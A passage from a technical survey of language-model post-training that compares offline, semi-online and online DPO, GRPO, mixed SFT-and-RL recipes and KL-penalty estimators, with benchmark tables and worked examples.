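In round 1, eight samples might contain 23 four times, 29 once, 27 twice and 21 once. A random correct sample is 23 four times out of five, and a random incorrect one is 27 two times out of three, so the most likely new pair repeats the stored one. With random selection, 29 is still the chosen answer a fifth of the time. Under the best-against-worst rule, 29 would never be chosen if the reward model scored 23 slightly higher and 23 was among the samples. After training on 23 over 27, most of the probability that 27 lost has gone to 23, but some has gone to 21, which is not the rejected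 answer in any pair in the buffer.

Round 2 starts with the updated generating model. Eight samples might now contain 23 five times, 29 once and 21 twice, so 21 is the rejected answer in the new pair. With β = 0.1 and the initial policy as the reference, the log-ratios are 0.34 for 23 and −1.79 for 27. The DPO loss gives the old pair a weight of σ(−0.213) = 0.45, almost as much as the new pair's 0.50, although 27 is now rare. Lowering the probability of a rare answer mainly raises that of the most likely answer. A removal rule based on loss would hardly distinguish the two pairs, whose losses are 0.59 and 0.70, but a rule based on age would separate them.

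Copying the policy into the reference as well would reset every log-ratio to zero. The old pair would regain its full weight of 0.50, and the penalty would no longer include the rise of 23 from 50% to 70%.

### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

In 2024, Guo and colleagues showed how to run the loop fully online with a method called online AI feedback. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that a binary verdict limits what the AI judge can contribute and that these losses, designed for stored data, are poorly suited to online training. It proposes training on numerical AI rewards instead.

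Lanchantin and colleagues tested how often the generating model needs updating. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with reference answers, and measured accuracy on three test sets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
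| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO gained a little over half as much as the best semi-online run. The four runs with fresh samples scored within two points of one another, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points, so waiting 100 updates between refreshes did not measurably lower the score. However, these errors reflect variation between repeated samples of answers, not between training runs.

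The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from real conversations and an open reward model. The AlpacaEval column gives length-adjusted win rates judged by GPT-4, and the Arena-Hard column gives scores judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 |
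| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples helped again, but online DPO did better on one benchmark and GRPO on the other. An interval of 100 updates made training too unstable here. With 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates amount to about 48 passes through the prompts. Offline training reuses the same pairs on every pass, so part of its deficit may come from repetition, which a larger stored dataset would reduce.

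The close match between online DPO and GRPO on mathematics has a simple explanation. In the mathematics runs with semi-online or online DPO, the reference moved together with the generating model. At s = 1 it therefore equals the policy when each update begins, both log-ratios are zero, and every pair has the same weight. Let g₊ be the average gradient of log π(y | x) over the correct responses to a prompt, and g₋ the average over the incorrect ones. Averaged over the random choice of pair, the DPO update is

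(β/2) (g₊ − g₋)

The version of GRPO in these experiments subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. With N responses, of which a fraction p are correct, its update is, apart from a small KL term,

N p (1 − p) (g₊ − g₋)

The DPO and GRPO updates have the same direction on any given set of responses. GRPO gives more weight to problems that the policy solves about half the time, whereas DPO weights all usable problems equally. In this setting, β only scales the DPO update and does not keep the policy close to the initial model. The objection in *Direct Advantage Regression* that DPO suits online training poorly is therefore weak when rewards are simply right or wrong.

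### Length, entropy and stability

Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO on mathematics was more likely to collapse into very short responses when the reference model stayed fixed than when it was updated during training, even though updating it removes the anchor to the initial model. Validation reward fell along with response length, and faster training also raised the risk of collapse. The researchers suspect the cause is the distribution of response lengths, which formed one cluster of very short responses and another of very long ones. Shorter responses were more often correct early in training, so a policy could earn reward by being brief. This explains why the responses became short, but not why updating the reference made collapse less likely.

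Responses to chat prompts grew longer because the reward model tends to give longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward, to avoid picking the model with the longest responses. The reference model stayed fixed in the chat runs. DPO used a β of 0.01 on chat and 0.1 on mathematics, and GRPO used 0.001 on both.

Average token entropy fell substantially in every mathematics run with fresh samples, under both DPO and GRPO, even when response length was stable. It fell less on chat prompts. Adding an entropy bonus to semi-online DPO, with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.0005, did not keep entropy steady. Entropy collapsed in these runs, but without a measure of variety among complete responses, it is unclear whether the model lost ways of solving a problem.

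Adding an SFT term on the chosen response, with a weight of 1, improved neither reward nor entropy. Razin and colleagues had found such a term useful against likelihood displacement, but the probability of the chosen responses did not fall much in these runs. Raising a small constant in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates, made sudden divergence less common. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size plus this constant. If the constant is tiny and the gradient is close to zero, noise can still produce large steps.

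Skills did not transfer between chat and mathematics prompts. Online DPO on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A run that mixed both kinds of prompt in every batch reached 57.3% and kept the chat gains. When training used one kind after the other, Math500 accuracy ended at 54.7% with mathematics last and 33.3% with chat last.

### When stored responses work better

All these runs started from a model that could already give good answers. Sun and colleagues compared several starting models, training each for two rounds on either fresh responses or the stored responses in UltraFeedback. The same model, PairRM, labelled both kinds by comparing responses in pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

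| Responses used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 gained more from fresh responses in both rounds. Zephyr first needed a round of stored responses, and fresh ones then raised its win rate by 12.5 points. It scored lower after two rounds of fresh responses than after a single round of stored ones. Phi-2 did slightly better with stored responses throughout, though its scores barely changed.

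Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak policy rarely samples a good answer, so it first needs varied pairs from elsewhere to learn what the judge prefers. After that, high-quality responses help more. To test the idea on Zephyr, they used responses from Llama-3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses added 5.4 points, about as many as Zephyr's own samples and far fewer than the 12.7 from stored responses. After a round on stored responses, the Llama-3 responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from more stored responses. These results fit the explanation, but the Llama-3 responses differed from the stored ones in both quality and variety, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

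Their practical test requires no training. The developer takes two fresh and two stored responses to each prompt and asks the judge to compare each fresh response with each stored one. If the fresh responses win more than half of the comparisons, the developer trains on them. Otherwise, the developer trains on the stored ones. Across five models with three starting points each, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, although the two sources sometimes differed by well under a point. The exception was Zephyr after a round of fresh responses. Its fresh responses won 58% of the comparisons, but the stored ones produced the larger gain.

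The quality of the stored data also affects how much fresh samples add. Pan and colleagues mixed 10% on-policy responses into UltraFeedback pairs. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses in the stored data were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poorer. A 20% share brought no further improvement in either case.

### Fresh responses or better labels

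A refresh adds new labels as well as new responses, and the labels could account for part of the gain. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, studied a judge trained only on the stored pairs. It can apply what it learned from those pairs to new responses, but it has no further information about what people prefer. Iterative DPO still beats offline DPO with this judge.

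The main experiment used 4,700 training prompts from a public dialogue dataset. A gold reward model built on Mistral-7B supplied the true preferences. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on the resulting pairs to score responses. Iterative DPO then ran in three rounds, each covering a third of the prompts. In each round, this preference model picked the best and worst of eight fresh responses per prompt.

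A DPO policy defines a preference model through its log-ratios, but a separate preference model gave probabilities closer to the gold model's and was better at finding the best and worst of several new responses. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the separate model's simpler output. Its last layer produces one number per response, whereas the policy's log-ratio sums terms from every token and depends on the whole vocabulary. When they flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise the false labels but the separate model could not.

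This led them to an offline method called DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation). It trains the separate preference model on the stored pairs, uses it to score those same pairs, and then trains the policy towards a softened label:

target probability = α + (1 − α) p̂

Here p̂ is the preference model's probability that the chosen response is better, and α sets how much weight the original label gets. If p̂ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, the target is 0.85. The loss stops widening the gap between the two responses once the policy's implied probability reaches the target, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing it towards 1. DP3O does not generate any new responses.

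The win rates below average each method's results against the starting model and against the dataset's chosen responses, with the gold model as judge.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 hours in total |

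Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO. In this table, it closes half of the gap between offline DPO and the third round of iterative DPO, with 42% less training time than iterative DPO. So better labels on old responses can provide a good part of the benefit of iteration. The rest may come from fresh responses, or from the sharper contrast between the best and worst of eight responses. On larger models trained with UltraFeedback, DP3O beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5 points for Mistral-7B and 1.1 for Llama-3-8B.

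In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, the automatic check can provide new information about every response the policy generates. Fresh responses can also be useful without labels, and HyPO uses them to compute its KL penalty.

### One judge in every round

A preference model that stays the same from round to round also repeats its errors. Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the stored labels before training the preference model. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still improved in every round and finished at 54.4%, ahead of offline DPO at 49.1% and behind DP3O at 59.6%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO left the policy worse than before training, by the gold model's scores. It scored 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third, while offline DPO scored 37.6%.

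A likely reason is that random flips partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a preference model turns the remaining error into a consistent scoring rule. Choosing the best and worst of eight responses then selects those with the most extreme scores under that rule, and every round trains the policy further in the same direction. DP3O does less damage because an uncertain preference model produces probabilities near one half, which soften the targets.

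A capable judge with a single bias can cause the same problem, as the growing length of the chat responses showed. Lanchantin and colleagues used one reward model both to label the pairs and to choose the checkpoint, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o judged the final results. Sun and colleagues also used PairRM both for the training labels and for the test that chooses between fresh and stored responses, so if PairRM overrates a style, the test favours whichever source has more of it.

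Correcting the reward model requires collecting new judgements of the current policy's responses, from people or another independent source, and retraining it on those judgements. Generating new responses alone does not correct it.

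## Experiments: mixing demonstrations, stored data and online samples

Developers of reasoning models usually train first with SFT on demonstrations, then with online reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a policy that never solves a hard problem earns no reward on it, but a demonstration in the same batch could supply a solution. Several groups therefore merged the two stages in 2025 and reported better results than staged training. A replication in 2026 traced much of that advantage to software errors in the staged baselines.

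### One loss with three weights

A joint run can minimise

L = w_D L_SFT + w_P L_DPO − w_R J

where J is the GRPO objective, including any KL penalty, and the weights apply to demonstrations, stored preference pairs and online samples. In staged training, only one weight is above zero at a time. HyPO sets w_D to zero and uses its fresh samples only for the KL penalty. The main trials each combine two of the three terms.

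Equal weights give the terms unequal influence because each term multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a different factor. For a demonstration, the factor is 1 throughout training. For a preference pair with β = 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. For an online group with a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate of p, it is p(1 − p) if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it falls from 0.25 at 50% success to 0.01 at 99%. In a joint run with fixed weights, the demonstrations therefore gain relative influence as the policy improves.

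The SFT term can also help keep the policy's answers varied. If half the demonstrations for the prime-number prompt answer 23 and half answer 29, the SFT loss, as a forward KL, keeps pulling the policy towards that even split, unlike the online reward. In a staged run, this pull stops when the SFT stage ends, and only a KL penalty towards the SFT model can then replace it.

### Stored responses in a policy gradient

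The gradient of expected reward is an average over the policy's own samples. To estimate it from responses that another model μ generated, the trainer has to multiply each one by an importance ratio:

gradient = E[ (π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) A ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from μ

Suppose a teacher model gives the answer 29 half the time and the policy gives it 1% of the time. The ratio of the policy's probability to the teacher's is 0.02. If the trainer treats the teacher's answer as the policy's own, it sets this ratio to 1 and gives the answer 50 times the correct weight. The result is closer to SFT weighted by the advantage, and no longer estimates the reward gradient.

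This bias also makes demonstrations useful. With the correct ratio, the average update is the same as with on-policy samples, so 29 would gain probability just as slowly, though more steadily. To learn a rare solution faster than on-policy training does, a method has to give it more weight than the exact correction allows.

Exact ratios are also impractical for long responses, because they multiply over tokens. If each of 4,000 tokens is 1% less likely under the policy than under the teacher, the ratio for the whole response is about 10⁻¹⁸. Trainers therefore use a separate ratio for each token, which doesn't correct for how seldom the policy would have written the preceding text. Under GRPO's clipping, a token with a ratio of 0.02 still receives a small upward push if the response has positive advantage, but no push if the advantage is negative, because the ratio is already below 1 − ε.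 *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with clipped token ratios in which weights on stored solutions fell as low as 0.001 and the gradients were noisy, with a sudden spike in size.

### Stored pairs and online groups in one batch

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, put stored pairs and online samples under a single GRPO loss. Their method, MBPO, trains multimodal models, which answer questions about images. Such models often answer from habits of language and ignore the picture, and the stored pairs target this fault:

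1. From 60,000 examples in an instruction dataset, a small model selects the 10,000 whose responses depend most on the image. It measures this as the response's log-probability with the image minus its log-probability with a blank one. These are the chosen responses.
2. An algorithm perturbs each image in 20 small steps so as to make the chosen response less likely.
3. The model answers the same question about the perturbed image, and its answer becomes the rejected response.

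The online part has about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions whose answers a program can check. The model samples 16 responses to each question. Every batch draws at random from both sources, so a batch of 16 prompts would average about 13 stored pairs and 3 online questions.

Chosen and correct responses receive a reward of 2, and rejected and incorrect ones receive 0. GRPO's normalisation turns the two rewards in a pair into advantages of +1 and −1, and a reward of 1 instead of 2 would give the same advantages. A stored pair has as much weight as an online question that the model answers correctly half the time. The pair keeps this weight throughout training, while the online question loses weight as the model masters it.

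MBPO applies no correction for where the stored responses came from. Its ratio compares the current policy with its own recent copy, as if that copy had written both responses. In the first update on a batch, the ratio is 1 and a pair contributes

½ [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

This is the direction of the DPO update, but without the weighting that helps keep DPO from degenerating. MBPO guards against degeneration with a KL penalty (β = 0.1) and by using rejected responses that are likely under the model, which should limit the squeezing effect. The usual sample estimate of the KL penalty is valid only for responses that the policy generated, so it does not work on the stored pairs.

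The ablation trained two Qwen models on each source alone and on both. MM-Vet tests models on general questions about images, and GPT-4o grades the answers. The hallucination rate is the percentage of image descriptions that mention an object not in the image.

| Training data | Qwen2-VL: MM-Vet | Qwen2-VL: hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL: MM-Vet | Qwen2.5-VL: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 10.9 | 62.2 | 14.1 |
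| Stored pairs | 59.8 | 7.8 | 61.3 | 7.5 |
| Online questions | 61.0 | 8.5 | 63.0 | 9.1 |
| Both | 61.6 | 7.5 | 64.4 | 6.4 |

Across ten measures, the mixture was best or tied for best on seven with Qwen2-VL and on six with Qwen2.5-VL. The evidence does not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that each component is essential. The mixed run had 12,000 prompts, against 10,000 or 2,000 for the single-source runs, so its lead may come from more data. No run trained on the stored pairs first and the online questions second, so the ablation cannot compare joint with staged training. In one case, changing the stored pairs helped more than mixing did. With 5 perturbation steps instead of 20, stored pairs alone lowered Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate to 4.5%, compared with 7.5% for the mixed run.

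### Demonstrations inside online groups

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) mixes demonstrations into GRPO. For each mathematics problem, its method, LUFFY, groups one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, with seven of the policy's own attempts. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward, so the demonstration gets more weight when fewer of the policy's attempts succeed. Its advantage is 0.875 if all seven fail, 0.125 if six succeed and zero if all seven succeed.

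The token ratio should divide the policy's probability by DeepSeek-R1's, but Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1, so the ratio is the policy's own probability for the token. They can then use existing datasets without running the teacher, and differences between the two models' tokenisers do not matter. SFT weights each demonstrated token's log-probability gradient by 1, whereas here a token with probability 0.01 has a weight of 0.01. The policy therefore learned mostly from tokens to which it already assigned high probability, and its entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary online training.

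To counter this, LUFFY replaces the ratio π with π/(π + 0.1). For tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, the gradient weights change from those same values to 0.08, 0.14 and 0.09, so rare tokens count about as much as common ones. Entropy then stayed above that of ordinary online training, and accuracy kept improving after the unshaped version had levelled off. These runs used no KL penalty.

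The comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks from other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Online RL without demonstrations | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Online RL plus an SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT, then online RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY beat online RL by 4.6 points in mathematics, but some of that lead may come from learning from a stronger teacher, which the online run did not have. The staged run had the same teacher, and LUFFY beat it by 1.9 points in mathematics. LUFFY also used 59% of the staged run's GPU time and read demonstrations about half as many times.

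*SRFT* (2025) applies both an SFT loss and a reinforcement learning loss to the demonstrations, and adds them to each group of the policy's own samples. The balance between the two losses changes during training with the policy's entropy. SRFT scored 53.2 on the same six mathematics benchmarks.

*RL-PLUS* (2025) keeps the importance ratio smaller by using multiple importance sampling, which divides the policy's probability by a mixture of several models' probabilities. If the policy and a recent copy of it both give a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the plain ratio of policy to teacher is 300. Dividing by an even mixture of the teacher and the copy reduces it to about 2. RL-PLUS also increases the advantage of correct steps to which the policy assigns low probability.

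### The corrected baseline

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two errors in the software behind several of these SFT baselines. When a batch does not fit into GPU memory, training code splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. The first error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, where one memory-saving setting passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser. The second was in OpenRLHF, which averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then took the mean of those averages. If one micro-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1 and another has 900 with an average loss of 2, the correct average is 1.9, but this procedure gives 1.5.

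Across six benchmarks, the SFT model scored 48.3 with both errors, 49.1 with only the averaging fixed, 53.4 with only the optimiser fixed and 54.0 with both fixed. A separate implementation in another library scored 53.8. Together, the errors lowered the score by more than five points, far more than LUFFY's 1.9-point lead over its staged baseline. The mixed methods ran on software without the optimiser error, so that error affected only the baselines.

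Another problem with SRFT's baseline was its learning rate, which was ten times lower than in the other papers. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced this SFT-only baseline, SRFT beat it by 7.6 points, but SRFT beat SFT with the usual settings by 2.1 points.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with corrected SFT followed by GRPO, on the dataset that LUFFY and SRFT used. They also reran LUFFY and ReLIFT, which alternates between RL and SFT on unsolved problems. The table includes HPT as well, which switches to SFT when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong.

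| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| LUFFY, published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| HPT, published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 |

In mathematics, staged training beats every mixed method, even when the mixed methods' scores are taken from their own papers, but SRFT remains ahead on the other subjects. On Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained on less mathematics, staged training scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5, though three of the five mixed scores came from papers that used a simpler prompt. The training curves suggest that LUFFY and ReLIFT fell so far behind because they had few correct answers to learn from. They never passed 30% correct in 500 steps, whereas in staged training Llama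 started the RL stage at about 60% after SFT.

The paper estimates that the run with 50 RL steps needed 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, less than LUFFY (6.7 × 10¹⁹) or ReLIFT (8.8 × 10¹⁹). The same formula gives about 14 × 10¹⁹ for the 500-step run, more than twice LUFFY's total, so part of that run's score may come from additional compute.

All these runs used the same teacher and dataset, but different amounts of imitation. The SFT stage makes three passes over 46,000 demonstrations, or 138,000 readings, while LUFFY's 500 steps with 128 problems each make 64,000. The replication shows that a well-tuned staged recipe beats the published mixed recipes with less compute, but not that separating the stages is better in itself. Testing that would require giving both recipes the same number of demonstration readings and the same compute. Limozin and colleagues also leave open whether a mixed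 stage would help after proper SFT, which none of the mixed-method papers tested.

A joint loss may also help preserve the model's general abilities. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a run with equal weights on the SFT and RL losses preserved them about as well as RL alone, while every recipe with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points outside mathematics. The proposed explanation, which is also relevant to forgetting, is that the RL signal keeps the model near its original distribution.

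### Mixing without a stronger teacher

Setlur and colleagues ran the comparison without a teacher. They selected 1,000 mathematics problems that a Llama model had failed in all of 512 attempts, and kept sampling from the model being trained until each problem had one correct solution. Their PrefixRL method cuts each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which produces 3,000 versions of the problems that already include the beginning of a solution. The policy then trains on these versions and the original problems.

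The policy generates every token after the cut, and the loss ignores the stored tokens before the cut, so the update needs no importance ratio for the stored text. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Prefix-RFT, an earlier method with a similar name, trains on the stored tokens as well as the generated ones and uses entropy-based clipping to stop the stored tokens dominating the update.

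Starting halfway through a solution makes success more likely, so fewer groups consist entirely of failures. The skill also transferred to the original problems, even in runs that trained only on versions with a supplied beginning. On one problem, the policy moved away from the stored approach. Most of the supplied beginnings mentioned a particular theorem, but the policy used it less and less and switched to another that had appeared in under 2% of its answers.

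The strongest baseline was SFT on the same 1,000 solutions followed by RL. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with half the compute, including the compute used to find the solutions, and its final accuracy on the training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, its single-attempt accuracy was 12% higher at equal compute. A better teacher does not explain the difference, since both methods learned from the model's own solutions, and neither does extra compute.

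Large differences between the SFT stages may explain why staged training lost to PrefixRL here but succeeded in the replication. The staged baseline here was trained on one solution for each of 1,000 problems, which is easy to memorise. Its token entropy fell as low as 0.01 during RL, and pass@64 began to drop after about 100 RL steps. Setlur and colleagues say that avoiding this would take a much larger set of solutions. Limozin and colleagues used 46,000 demonstrations and saw entropy stay roughly constant during RL. PrefixRL has therefore beaten staged training where correct solutions are scarce, but nobody has compared the two on a large set of demonstrations.

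Imitation can also work well without a frontier teacher. *DeReason* (2026) trained models on identical problems with either SFT or RL, using a model of moderate ability to produce the SFT answers. SFT did better as the number of problems grew. The answers still came from a different model than the one being trained, so they supplied information that RL could obtain only by sampling.

### How the SFT stage affects later gains

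A high score after SFT does not guarantee a high score after RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), more passes over the demonstrations kept raising the SFT score but reduced the gain from RL, and the best model after SFT was usually not the best after RL. However, with the same SFT compute, one pass over a larger dataset gave a lower score after RL than a few passes over a smaller one.

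Models with the same average score can differ greatly in how much they benefit from RL. A model that solves every problem half the time gets both right and wrong answers in 99% of its groups of eight. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, the answers in each group are all right or all wrong. SFT that makes a model too certain moves it towards this second case. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found over-confident token probabilities and large parameter changes in over-trained models. RL then improved those models less, although their gradients were larger.

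The best amount of SFT varies between experiments. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents that navigate screens with one to five passes of SFT and found the highest final reward after one. *EvoLM* (2025) varied the number of passes over 100,000 examples from 1 to 32. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks peaked at two to four passes, and the gain from RL shrank as SFT continued. The gain also shrank when the number of examples rose from 50,000 to 400,000 with one pass over each. The final score is a better test of harm than the gain from RL, because a model that has learned more from SFT has less left to gain.

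*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found no harm from long SFT. Results after RL rose sharply once the SFT loss had fallen to about 0.16 and peaked at a loss near 0.05. Continuing SFT to a loss of 0.0004, when the model had almost memorised its data, did not change them. Finding the right stopping point therefore requires trial RL runs on the task.

How the SFT data is organised also matters. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) trained models on text without written-out reasoning and on solutions with it, either in that order or mixed in one stage. Of the five strategies compared, mixing scored lowest before RL but highest after it on all three benchmarks shown. The paper's explanation is that the final reasoning stage overwrote part of what the model had learned from the other text, while mixing kept it available for RL.

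## Experiments: changing the KL penalty

LUFFY trained without a KL penalty, DeepSeekMath used a β of 0.04, and MBPO used 0.1. These choices differ partly because the penalty has several uses. It can keep the policy where a reward model is accurate, stabilise training on old samples, or preserve abilities that the reward does not measure, and a given run may need only one of these. The penalty's effect also depends on more than β, including how the code estimates the divergence, the direction of the divergence and the choice of reference model.

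The experiments below use verifiable rewards, except that a method with two reference models uses rewards from learned preferences and AI judges, and a distillation study uses no reward.

### Runs without a penalty

DAPO, an open recipe for online training with verifiable rewards, removes the KL penalty. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), it does so to allow freer exploration and to save memory, since the trainer no longer needs a reference model.

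Their experiments partly support this choice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using fresh samples and β between 0.05 and 1. Among the settings that trained stably, a lower β gave higher accuracy. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and the run without a penalty did better than the runs with β = 0.1. These scores are average accuracies, so they would not show whether the models had lost alternative solutions.

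*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) found the opposite in a much smaller setting. Kaddour trained two-layer transformers from scratch to reverse a sequence of binary tokens, with a reward only if every token was right. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt. The table gives the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake after training.

| Sequence length | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
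|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

The KL reference is usually an SFT checkpoint, but a model trained from scratch has none, so Kaddour penalised divergence from π_old, the copy that generated the current batch. Because π_old changes with every batch, the penalty doesn't limit total drift. It also has no effect on the first update for each batch, when the policy and π_old are identical. It matters only because the trainer goes over each batch several times, and the later updates can move the policy far from the one that produced the samples.

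In another test, with sequences of length 8 and 32 responses per prompt, about 90% of groups initially contained only failures. When Kaddour dropped every group with identical rewards from the loss, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Identical rewards give zero advantage, so dropping these groups removed only their KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards π_old. The penalty can therefore help keep the policy steady even on groups that provide no training signal about the task.

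The size of the benefit may depend on the training schedule. GRPO's error in this setting was 4.3% with one pass over each batch, 37.6% with two and 1.1% with sixteen. This pattern is erratic, so any single comparison is hard to generalise. Kaddour also trained language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, but did not vary the penalty in those experiments.

Shah and colleagues found a similar need for a KL penalty in larger models trained on old samples. In asynchronous training, some processors generate responses while others update the policy, so the responses come from a policy several updates behind. They trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with a β of only 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, and adding a suitable one stabilised it. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at level 10. Here the reference was the fixed initial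 model, so the penalty can stabilise training without the moving reference that Kaddour used.

The evidence for dropping the penalty is strongest when training uses fresh samples and right-or-wrong rewards. Comparing DAPO with ordinary GRPO does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because DAPO also widens the upper clipping limit. In one set of mathematics runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that wider limit caused training to crash.

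### What the code penalises

A trainer has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Write ℓ for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of a sampled token, and r for π_ref/π, the inverse of the ratio inside the logarithm. Three estimators are in use:

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = r − 1 + ℓ

Averaged over the policy's own samples, k1 and k3 equal the reverse KL exactly, while k2 only approximates it. k3 is also never negative, and it is much less noisy than k1 when the policy is near the reference. For example, if the reference splits evenly between 23 and 29 and the policy has moved to 55% and 45%, the standard deviation is 0.10 for k1 and below 0.001 for k3. k3 loses this lower noise as the policy moves further from the reference. At 90% and 10%, the standard deviations are 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3.

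An exact value does not guarantee an exact gradient. The average of an estimator k changes for two reasons when the policy changes. The value of k for each response changes, and so does the frequency with which the policy produces each response:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ log π(y | x)]

Training code usually computes only one of these terms. Code that adds the estimate to the loss, as GRPO does, differentiates the estimate and so computes the first term. Code that subtracts β times the estimate from the reward, as PPO traditionally does, treats the estimate as a constant and computes the second term.

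In the prime-number example, when the policy gives 90% to 23 and 10% to 29, the reverse KL is 0.37, as before, and its gradient with respect to the logit of 23 minus the logit of 29 is 0.20. The gradient is positive, so the penalty pushes the policy back towards the even split.

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient if placed in the reward | Gradient if placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
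| k2 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The k1 estimator works only when it is placed in the reward. In the loss, its expected gradient is the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own samples, which is always zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. An experiment that puts k1 in the loss therefore can't show whether the KL penalty helps.

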